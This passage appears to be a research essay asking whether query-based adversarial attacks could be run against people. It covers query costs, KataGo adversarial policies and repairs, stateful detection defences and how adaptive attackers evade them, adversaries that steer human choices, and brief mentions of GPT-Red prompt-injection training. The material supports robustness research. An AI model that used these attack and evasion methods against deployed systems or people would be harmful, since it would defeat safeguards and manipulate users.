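where p is the true rate. Near 50%, 100 answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 2,500 answers give 1 point. Each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many answers.

Ilyas and colleagues estimated a gradient from 50 noisy copies of a picture. Doing the same with a person, and measuring each copy's choice rate with a standard error of one percentage point, would take 125,000 answers, or about 104 hours at three seconds each. At this rate, all 11,550 queries of their median attack would take one viewer about two years and nine months of answering day and night.

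No sensible experimenter would spend the answers this way. It is better to show each random pattern once and average over many patterns, as Chen and colleagues do, because the noise in the answers then averages out together with the randomness of the patterns. But the noise is still expensive. Suppose a typical pattern shifts a viewer's choice rate from 50% to 51%. If we score the two possible answers as +1 and −1, their average is then only 0.02. A noise-free label always has the correct sign, and the corresponding figure for it is 0.80, the average size of a number drawn from a standard bell curve. The number of human answers needed to match one noise-free label is

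(0.80 / 0.02)² = 1,600

Each label would take a person 1,600 answers, or 80 minutes at three seconds per answer. The 100 labels in the first round of HopSkipJump would take 160,000 answers, or about 133 hours, and the attack needs many rounds.

The one-point shift is an assumption, and nobody has measured the shift for changes this small. If it were a tenth of a point, each label would need 160,000 answers. The experimenter could use stronger patterns, since a pattern that shifts the choice rate ten times as far needs only a hundredth of the answers. But a strong pattern shows how the viewer responds to large changes, which may not reveal much about the best direction for a small one. When each label needs so many answers, using 40% fewer queries makes almost no difference.

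Noisy answers also disrupt the binary search that finds the boundary. For a picture of 150,528 values, Chen and colleagues' setting requires about 26 successive halvings when minimising the total length of the change. Each halving relies on one answer, and a single mistake sends the search permanently into the wrong half. A viewer who answers wrongly 5% of the time would make at least one mistake in about three searches out of four. Near the boundary, where the picture is ambiguous, even a careful viewer's answers are close to random. The experimenter would have to repeat each question or use a search method that tolerates errors, and either would increase the number of questions.

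### Searches that did query people

Some experimenters have used people's answers to choose which picture to show next. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the least information a person needs to recognise an object. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, they cropped a photograph or reduced its resolution, asked people what it showed, and repeated this until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object.

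The researchers found that people's ability to recognise a cropped image drops abruptly as the crop shrinks. On average, the share of people who recognised the smallest recognisable crop was 71 percentage points higher than the share who recognised the next smaller one. For computer vision programs given the same crops, the gap was only 14 points. The researchers concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lacked.

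*Less than Meets the Eye*, from the Weizmann Institute of Science, reports that the team enlisted thousands of people for the search. One person could not have done it alone, because someone who has recognised a horse in a large crop knows what to look for in a smaller one. Each crop needed only a modest number of answers, however, because the effect was so large. Thirty answers give a standard error of at most about 9 points, which easily separates a crop that 90% of people recognise from one that 20% recognise. An attacker looking for one-point shifts would need far more answers.

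This search shows that small changes can have large effects on human recognition when the picture is already close to the limit, but it did not produce adversarial examples in the usual sense. Cropping discards part of the picture, and the people who failed mostly lacked information, while the panda photograph still had everything a viewer needs. The comparison with machines also has an access problem, this time in the machines' favour, because the researchers used human answers to find the crops at which people fail. Programs may fail just as abruptly at other crops, but only a search using the programs' own answers would find them. A later study selected crops with an exhaustive machine-based search, and some of them met Ullman and colleagues' definition of a minimal image.

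Most experiments use machines for the search and bring in people only at the end. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, and a single run could try up to 11,000 images, while their whole experiment collected 10,080 human judgements.

### Searches that queried neurons

Neuroscientists have run longer searches on monkeys, using the activity of single neurons as feedback. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes and tests a method that Ponce and others, including Xiao and Kreiman, had applied to macaques in 2019. A neural network called a generator turns lists of numbers into pictures. The experimenter shows the monkey the pictures and counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that the neuron fires in response to each. A program then keeps and recombines the lists that produced the strongest responses, and the generator makes the next set of pictures from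 the new lists. The experimenter never needs to know how the neuron is connected.

In the 2019 recordings, this produced pictures that strongly excited neurons in the monkeys' primary visual cortex, an early stage of the visual system, and inferior temporal cortex, a late stage important for recognising objects. Xiao and Kreiman call 10,000 presentations "relatively small and accessible" for a typical experiment of this kind. That is close to the median number of queries used by Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack.

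The search is feasible because neurons respond quickly and their responses are graded. Xiao and Kreiman consider a fifth of a second a realistic time for counting spikes, so 10,000 counts would take about 33 minutes, not including pauses between pictures. They assume about 20 spikes for a good picture, and under their noise model a single count would typically be off by about 4 or 5 spikes. An experimenter learns much less from one keypress by a person than from one of these counts.

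Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on units of artificial networks, where they could compare the result with every photograph in a large collection. A unit that had learned to detect goldfish gave a response of 30.7 to the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.6 to the best of more than 1.4 million. After 500 generations of 20 pictures each, its response to the evolved picture was 72.4. Results were similar for other units in most layers of several networks.

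They also made the units as noisy as neurons. Without noise, two methods that estimate gradients, including the one Ilyas and colleagues had used, beat the breeding method in the later layers. With noise, neither beat it in any layer tested, and the plain finite-difference method often failed to find good pictures at all. Breeding still worked for about half the units when a good picture produced only 5 spikes, except in the deepest layer. This suggests that an experimenter querying people should not simply copy the best attack on networks, because noisy answers change how the methods rank.

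The generator makes the search easier by giving the attacker fewer values to vary. The number of answers needed for an estimate of a given quality grows roughly in proportion to the number of those values. Reznik and colleagues' search, which also used a generator, varied 130 values. All else being equal, that needs about 1,200 times fewer answers than varying 150,528 pixel values, which nearly offsets the 1,600-fold penalty for noise. But a generator of this kind makes whole new pictures, and it cannot produce most of the pictures within four steps of a given photograph. A search that a person could finish in a few days would therefore leave most of those small changes untested.

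The monkey searches did not have to stay close to a starting photograph, so the program could change the pictures by any amount. They also measured one neuron at a time, which is weak evidence of what the monkey took the picture to be. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that a single neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Driving such a neuron to its limit does not necessarily make the animal mistake one thing for another.

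## What changes when the target remembers earlier attempts?

The query counts for HopSkipJump and similar searches are based on the assumption that the target stays the same from the first query to the thousandth. That is true of a frozen network but not of a person, who remembers the earlier pictures.

### What a frozen target gives an attacker

A frozen target makes the same mistake each time it sees the same input. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works through the simplest attack that relies on this. The attacker shows a classifier ordinary test photographs until it gets one wrong, then shows it that photograph repeatedly. If the classifier errs on 2% of photographs, the attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake, so the classifier gets about 9,950 of 10,000 tries wrong. To get only 5% of the tries wrong, it would need an error rate of about one in ten thousand on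 ordinary photographs.

Randomizing a classifier's answers gives limited protection. If the right answer for some picture isn't the classifier's most likely one, an attacker who keeps showing that picture gets a wrong answer at least half the time. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once the attacker has found a weak point.

Freezing the target also makes attempts comparable. A gradient estimated from queries is valid only if the target stays the same between the answers being compared. Suppose a pattern would raise a viewer's rate of choosing "dog" from 50% to 51%, but the viewer becomes two percentage points less likely to choose "dog" between the two measurements. The experimenter records a fall of one point and changes the picture in the wrong direction.

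An attacker can also practice on a copy of the target. In Goodfellow's example, a camera at a guarded building identifies visitors by their faces, and an intruder hopes to pass as someone else by wearing glasses with a specially designed pattern. If the intruder has to test each pair at the door, every attempt risks arrest, so even a fairly weak system may be a good deterrent. But if the system is on sale, the intruder can buy one, test glasses at home without that risk, and go to the building once with a pair that works. Nobody at the building learns of the failed attempts.

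### What memory is worth

Suppose each try has a chance p of fooling the target, and earlier tries make no difference. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a target resists 999 tries in 1,000 and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 5,000 tries has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that each failure makes the target slightly more wary and cuts the chance of success by 1%. The chance on try k is then 0.001 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. The probability of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the chances on the separate tries, and that sum has a limit however many tries there are:

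0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

The exact limit is about 0.095, and the attacker gets nearly all of this in the first 500 of 5,000 tries.

| Chance of success after each failure | At least one success in 5,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.001 | 0.993 | 693 |
| Falls by 1% each time | 0.095 | Never reached |
| Falls by 1% each time, but never below 0.0001 | 0.43 | About 6,300 |
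| Rises by 1% each time | Practically 1 | About 210 |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true rate for people looking at altered pictures. The third row matters because people forget and get tired, and a viewer whose wariness has a limit can only delay a patient attacker.

Whether failures have any effect also depends on whether the target notices them. Someone who sees an altered picture of a panda and correctly says "panda" has no sign that anything went wrong, and may have nothing to learn. Memory might therefore protect viewers very little in an experiment with invisible changes, whereas the loser of a game knows about the loss.

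### The Go program that kept losing

The clearest demonstration of how an attacker can exploit a target that does not learn from earlier attempts comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an attacking program, called an adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. The adversary could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

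One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they repeated the training against the repaired program.

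The new adversary learned a different attack. It sets up a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This trick also worked when KataGo searched possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of continuations examined. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

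The adversary beats KataGo without playing Go well. A novice on the research team beat it, and in a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner. It struggled against opponents that used search for nearly the first 500 million of its 545 million training steps. The researchers lost only computing time in those defeats, and the fixed copy of KataGo didn't learn from its wins.

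People had been playing against KataGo and studying with it since 2019, and much of that play was by strong players. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before training against a frozen copy exposed them. Strong human players could also have undiscovered weaknesses, since their opponents have only ever had ordinary play in which to find them.

The beginners' victories over the adversary are also weaker evidence of human robustness than they look. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo, so these games were a failed transfer attack. The researchers suspect that an accurate model of its human opponents wouldn't have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. But nobody has trained an adversary from the start against one unchanging human player.

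### Repairing it

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions from the ring attack, at first in 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when that network used only 32 visits of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

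Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions for a year or more. They also put a 2022 network through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. Finally, they trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and most other Go programs use.

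| Target | Visits per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, 5 months of ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that the repairs made KataGo worse, because the adversaries differed and some had more training than others. The repairs made attacks take more computing but didn't stop them. After the nine rounds, with at least a modest amount of search, KataGo almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against, including those from much earlier rounds. A new adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the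 target, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

One adversary found a trick that did not involve rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that none of their defences withstood an adversary that could keep learning. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

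Later work has made the networks better at judging rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it cut the adversary's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a substantial gain against a known attack, but the results from the earlier repairs suggest waiting for an adversary trained against the new network before calling it robust.

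The Go experiments did not test what a human player would do after losing a game this way, so we can only guess. A strong player would probably review the game, find the move that would have saved the ring, and watch for rings from then on. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against the ring attacks virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger, and people can easily explain this to novices. KataGo's developers needed months of training games to teach the program a defence, and that defence failed against slight variations of the attack that make little difference to a person.

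A human player might still draw the wrong lesson from the loss, or might be vulnerable to some other trick that people handle as badly as KataGo handles the ring. But an adversary would have to find that trick while playing someone who remembered the earlier games.

### Machines that respond to attempts

Goodfellow notes that training updates are unreliable and can often ruin a model, so it is safer for developers to test one version thoroughly and then freeze it. Recording queries is an easier way to add memory, and it leaves the network unchanged.

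This is stateful detection, which *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed as a new class of defence. Searches that rely on queries ask about many nearly identical pictures, such as the 50 noisy copies in each of Ilyas and colleagues' gradient estimates. Ordinary users seldom do. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts: a store of past queries, a function H that reduces each picture to a compact description, and a threshold τ. A new picture x raises the alarm if

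similarity(H(x), H(q)) > τ for any stored picture q

A service that remembers earlier attempts can refuse to answer or close the account when it detects an attack. Blacklight, one such defense, cut the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%.

A defense can look for warning signs other than similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a method that flags accounts sending many pictures for which the network's two highest probabilities are nearly equal. These pictures lie close to the boundary between two labels, where attackers who see only labels send many of their queries.

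Successive stills from a security camera look alike, so a similarity threshold may flag a harmless customer as an attacker. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that comparing individual queries is fragile against attackers who know about the check and adapt to it. So a 0% success rate for existing attacks, like KataGo's 50 straight wins over the old adversary, doesn't show that the defence would hold against an adapted attack. Stateful detection also doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't need to search on the target. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy prepared pictures on open models and only then tried them on commercial ones, there was no long run of similar queries to detect.

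A system that checks its inputs for signs of an attack remembers less than a person does. It may detect that someone is searching for a mistake, but the network behind it doesn't change, so a picture that fools it today will fool it tomorrow if it gets past the check. Goodfellow gives the example of a defence that stores every input and declines to classify any that comes up again. Against an attacker who repeats one known mistake, this brings the error rate back to at most the ordinary 2%. He doesn't propose it for real use, since two people may innocently ask a spam filter about the same e-mail. It also fails against an attacker with a copy of the model, who can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once.

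Other defences change what the network computes while it is in use, by running an extra round of optimisation on each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a range of them for image classification and found none significantly better than a comparable fixed defence. Some made the underlying network slower and easier to fool. The researchers still consider the approach promising. Their results show that a target can change constantly without becoming harder to attack, because the changes help only if they remove weaknesses faster than the attacker finds them.

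Retraining after an attack is the closest machine equivalent of learning from a loss. *GPT-Red* (2026) automates this for language models by training an attacking model and a defending model together. The attacks are prompt injections, instructions planted in material the defending model reads. The defender's resistance to a separate set of attacks rose fairly steadily during training, and it rose fastest and furthest when the attacker was learning too. Successful attacks did not always work on other models, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had tailored them to its opponent.

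A model that improves steadily against the attacks it meets in training resembles KataGo in the middle of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds. Its rising score doesn't show whether a new attacker, with plenty of time to train against the final version, would break it. The model stops changing again once the company ends training and releases it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might do better if it updated while the adversary was still learning. Some evidence from earlier versions of KataGo is consistent with this. As Wang and colleagues' adversary specialised in beating the newest KataGo network, its win rate against a much earlier network fell. The earlier, weaker network apparently didn't detect the traps, but it made more routine defensive moves, which happened to spoil them. An attacker who practises on one version of a target may have similar trouble with a later version.

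### Attacking the way people learn

Memory gives a person some protection, but an attacker can also exploit it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained adversaries to steer people's choices by controlling what they experienced.

Training the adversaries directly on people was not feasible, because people answer slowly and training needs a great many answers. In one task, the researchers compared 18 settings of the adversary at nine stages of training, using 2,000 simulated sessions of 100 choices for each combination, or 32.4 million choices in total. One person answering every three seconds without a break would need about three years.

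So they used a surrogate, a small recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. They trained it on records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. Then they froze its weights and trained an adversary against it. In two of the three tasks, the network also updated its state after every choice a new participant made during the live session, and the adversary used that state to decide what to do next.

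In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary tried to make people prefer a particular square by deciding, before each choice, which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. The researchers fitted the surrogate to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

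In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square early, until the simulated person had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so the rewards counted towards the 25 but the person didn't collect them. When the person tried the other square anyway, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

The second task measured self-control. People saw 350 shapes, and had to press a key for the common kind (90% of the total) and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person's responses. After fitting the surrogate to 770 people, the researchers tested 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary spread the rare shapes through the task but put more of them towards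 the end, when people were more likely to slip. About two extra errors in 350 shapes is a small effect, though the adversary had little control and no feedback.

In the third task, an investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could hand over any part of them. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary, playing the trustee, decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played against 209 people and earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random or an adversary trained for fairness. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version played against 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the other trustees did.

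These adversaries also had a frozen target, the rule for how people's choices respond to experience. People share enough of that rule that a model of some people can be used to attack others. The model had to be of the right kind of learner, however. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target square only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that network.

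In the task with two squares, a person who ignored all the feedback and chose at random would have been immune. The participants were vulnerable because they sensibly returned to choices that had been rewarded. In the trust task, each generous repayment made the next investment more likely, so the adversary's early rounds improved its chances in later ones. This resembles the last row of the table of chances, where experience makes the target easier to fool and the attacker reaches an even chance of success in about 210 tries instead of 693.

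The comparison with images and Go has limits. Someone who prefers one of two equally rewarded squares hasn't made a mistake, unlike a viewer who wrongly sees a gibbon, though responses in the second task can be plainly wrong. The sessions were also short, with 100 choices, 350 shapes or ten rounds. A person who lost money to the same trustee every week might well stop investing, and the adversary would then need a new strategy and a new model of a more suspicious investor.

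## Can adversarial images fool people who see them only briefly?

Dezfouli and colleagues could steer people's choices because they had a surrogate that learned much as people do. For pictures, the closest surrogates available in 2018 were image classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues used ten of them to design altered photographs, which they showed to people for about a sixteenth of a second.

### The 2018 experiment

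An image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another one, so the researchers averaged the scores of ten ImageNet classifiers and attacked the average. They placed a simulated retina in front of each classifier. The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, and the simulated retina blurs images similarly, using measurements from macaques and the viewer's distance from the screen. Gradients pass through the blur, so the attack did not rely on detail viewers could not have seen.

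Many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", are too specific for most people. The researchers merged some of them into six familiar classes and paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. To attack a photograph of a cat, they followed the combined gradient of ten classifiers towards "dog", changing each pixel value by 2 out of 255 at a time and by at most 32 in total. That limit is eight times the one in RobustBench's ImageNet tests, and viewers could see the change. The researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten classifiers.

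Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial, a person looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The person had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Psychologists call this a forced choice because there is no button for "neither" or "don't know".

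Almost any pattern laid over a photograph makes it harder to recognise when shown briefly, so extra mistakes alone would not show that people had responded to the adversarial pattern specifically. As a control, the researchers turned each pattern upside down before adding it to its photograph. The flipped pattern changes the pixel values by the same amounts but no longer lines up with the cat. It changed the answers of two test networks in at most 1.5% of cases.

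The flipped pattern does not rule out the possibility that people make mistakes because the original pattern hides part of the animal. A pattern designed for a particular cat may cover the cat's ears, while the upside-down version falls on the wall behind. People would then make more mistakes with the original, even if nothing in it looked like a dog. The researchers therefore added trials in which neither answer was right. For example, they would alter a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a limit of 40 steps, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. The photograph contains no cat for the pattern to hide, and a person unaffected by the pattern would choose "dog" half the time.

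The altered pictures fooled the two test networks, which were not used to design them, in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. But both networks closely resembled some of the surrogates. One, for example, was a ResNet V2 50, and the ten surrogates included a separately trained ResNet V2 50. A transfer attack on a network of the same design as the surrogate is called a gray-box test. No surrogate was as similar to a brain, so the networks were easier targets than the people for a reason unrelated to understanding.

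The altered pictures affected people too. When neither answer was right, people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for spiders and snakes. When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes. Each person worked on up to three pairs, which gave 91 sets of answers. In 69 sets, accuracy was lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, and in 61 it was lower than on pictures with the flipped pattern.

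*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect. The altered pictures raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped control. The 2023 team includes all seven of the 2018 researchers, and the paper's first experiment is the 2018 one. The numbers of participants are identical, and according to a note on the data, the experiment first appeared in 2018. The two papers therefore provide one experiment with brief, masked pictures and no independent replication of it.

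### What a time limit does

Elsayed and colleagues had two reasons for showing the pictures so briefly. One was that brief viewing may make the brain work more like a feed-forward network. The ten classifiers pass information in one direction only, while the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feed-forward ones. Feedback takes time, and a flash followed by masks leaves less time for it.

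The other reason is statistical. With unlimited time, people almost never mistake a cat for a dog, so a small influence on their judgement produces hardly any mistakes to count. Suppose a viewer receives noisy evidence and answers correctly whenever it favours the right class. Then

accuracy = Φ(s)

where s is the average strength of the evidence, measured in units of its noise, and Φ(s) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below s. An adversarial pattern that pushes the evidence the wrong way by δ lowers the accuracy to Φ(s − δ).

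A δ of 0.25 lowers a viewer's accuracy from 99.9% to 99.77%, which is about one extra mistake in 800 answers. The same δ lowers an accuracy of 75% to 66%, or about one extra mistake in 12 answers. An ordinary experiment would detect only the second drop.

Showing an image briefly can reveal an influence that was already there, or it can create one by cutting off processing that would have removed it. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with a timed experiment. The alternative is to give people unlimited time and find another way to detect a small influence.

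### Altered pictures without a time limit

In three further experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues put two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, left them on the screen until the person answered, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions show the same thing, so the photograph's actual content cannot determine the answer. The changes were also much smaller, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

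The surrogates were six ImageNet classifiers. Because people took part online on screens of different sizes, the researchers designed the patterns to still work when rotated, shrunk or shifted. Each person answered 96 real questions and 8 with an obvious answer. The researchers used the obvious ones to exclude people who were not paying attention.

| Experiment | People | The two pictures | Question | Shift from 50% (95% interval) |
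|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat photograph altered towards "cat", and the same one altered away from "cat" | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same one with the pattern flipped left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same one altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 5 to 7 points |

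The researchers used several classes, and the cats and trucks here are examples.

Each experiment has a weakness that another avoids. In Experiment 2, altering a picture of a cat towards "cat" might simply sharpen it. In Experiment 3, the unflipped pictures looked more distorted, although a separate test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. Experiment 4 avoids both problems by showing the same two pictures with two different questions. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted picture would choose the same one both times and score 50%. But the questions can be odd, such as which of two pictures of omelettes looks more like a cat.

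The shift grew with the size of the change, and it was statistically reliable in all three experiments even at 2 steps. In Experiment 4, people then chose the picture that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in designing the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. To compare the two, suppose that the pattern decides the answer in a share q of trials and the rest are guesses:

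rate = q + (1 − q)/2

For the people q is 4%, and for the network it is 71%.

Only a large experiment could have found a shift of two points. If each person saw the four sizes equally often, the 389 people gave about 9,300 answers at each size, and the standard error was about half a point. One person would have to give about 2,500 answers before a two-point shift equaled twice the standard error.

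The participants were not fooled in the ordinary sense. They made relatively few errors when asked to identify single altered pictures, even at 16 steps. It is a separate question whether preferring one of two omelette pictures can be a mistake.

The size of the shift also depends on the surrogate. In another experiment, the researchers designed one picture of each pair on convolutional networks and the other on self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly. With changes of up to 16 steps, people judged the self-attention picture more like the target class in 60% to 63% of cases. The self-attention patterns contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with that difference. A transfer attack that uses a different surrogate might therefore produce larger shifts in people than the small ones in the other experiments.

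### Whether more time makes a target robust

Elsayed and colleagues assumed, with little evidence, that their pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. They invited readers to look at the pictures for themselves and surveyed 13 participants by e-mail about a picture of a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake when it was flashed briefly.

The researchers offered two explanations. One is that people are fundamentally more robust once they have time to use feedback. The other is that people with time remain highly vulnerable, but attacks designed on feed-forward networks don't transfer to them. An attack designed on a faithful model of the whole visual system, including its feedback connections, could help distinguish the two, but the researchers did not make one. It would also fail on people with time if the first explanation is right, and succeed if the second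 is.

Both explanations assume that the effect disappears when people have more time, and the later results count against this. Veerabadran and colleagues also repeated the cat-and-dog test on 50 people with no time limit. The error rate was 8.9% for the control pictures and 13.5% for the adversarial ones, which is a push of about 0.24 in the bell-curve model. If people in the timed experiment were right about 75% to 85% of the time on the control pictures, their extra errors correspond to a push of 0.12 to 0.33. The pattern may thus have influenced people about as much without the time limit as with it, and the brief display may mainly have made the influence easier to detect.

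This comparison is rough because the two groups took the test under different conditions, and the untimed test covered only cats and dogs. An error rate of 8.9% is also high for an untimed choice between two animals, so some of the errors were probably careless, and the model ignores these. Veerabadran and colleagues also suspect that a 32-step pattern partly hides the animal. The paired experiments avoid that problem, and the influence also persisted in them without a time limit. So attacks designed on feed-forward networks transfer to people who have time, but only weakly.

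The response times in the 2018 experiment seem to suggest that taking more time protects people. When neither answer was right, only quick answers were reliably biased towards the targeted class. But people chose their own speed, and a pattern that happened to look very like the targeted class, such as a dog, may have caused both the quick answers and the bias.

Even if people are more robust than networks, feedback is only one possible explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues list three others: people see a far richer world than training photographs show, they use vision for many purposes besides naming things, and they perceive objects in three dimensions. They cite studies in which each kind of change, including adding feedback connections, made networks more robust.

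Machines allow a cleaner test of extra processing, because an experimenter can vary the amount and keep everything else fixed. In Wang and colleagues' Go experiments, KataGo did better against the ring attack with about 2,400 times as much search per move, but still lost most games. Extra computation can also do harm, as it did for some image classifiers that Croce and colleagues tested.

Tseng and colleagues' results show how extra computation can make a target look safer than it is. One of their adversaries usually beat the repaired KataGo when KataGo searched little, and almost never when it searched eight times as much. Anyone who had tested only that adversary might have concluded that more search solved the problem. But a different adversary, trained against the same network, won most of its games at the higher setting. Under the second explanation, the same is true of people, and a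 better attack would succeed where the tested one failed.

The comparison with Go has an important limit. The designers of both adversaries could play them against KataGo with its search running and see whether the attack worked, but Elsayed and colleagues had no comparable access to the feedback processing in a person's brain.

### Guessing the machine's label

Another group of experiments gave people unlimited time and asked about the machine's answer. In the early experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), most of the pictures were "fooling images", which show no object but are confidently labelled as one by a network. For example, a network labelled an orange-yellow blob a "bagel". The researchers told people that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its label.

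Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between two labels for adversarial images, the machine's and a random one. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance. Similar majorities did so in tests with up to 48 labels. In one version the researchers asked "What is this?", and the results barely changed. They concluded that human and machine classification of adversarial images are robustly related.

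Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement for each test.

| Test | Chance | Average agreement | People counted as agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Eight pictures resembling television static | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
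| Altered handwritten digits | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Altered 3D objects | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The figures in the last column look impressive mainly because of how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. In the test with 48 labels and 48 pictures, they counted a person as agreeing with the machine if the two matched on at least two of the pictures, and they also counted half of the people who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing blindfolded would count as agreeing under this rule. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this test matched the machine on even half of the pictures. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post, applies a stricter statistical test to the first experiment, which lowers the 98% to 81%.

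The two teams also disagree about why people beat chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that people agreed with the machine mostly on a few pictures that resembled their labels, such as "chain-link fence". For many others, people seemed to use colour or shape to rule out labels. To test this, the researchers showed people a glowing orange curve that the machine labels "volcano" and offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which can have a glowing orange curve. Across ten pictures with competing labels like these, people agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time.

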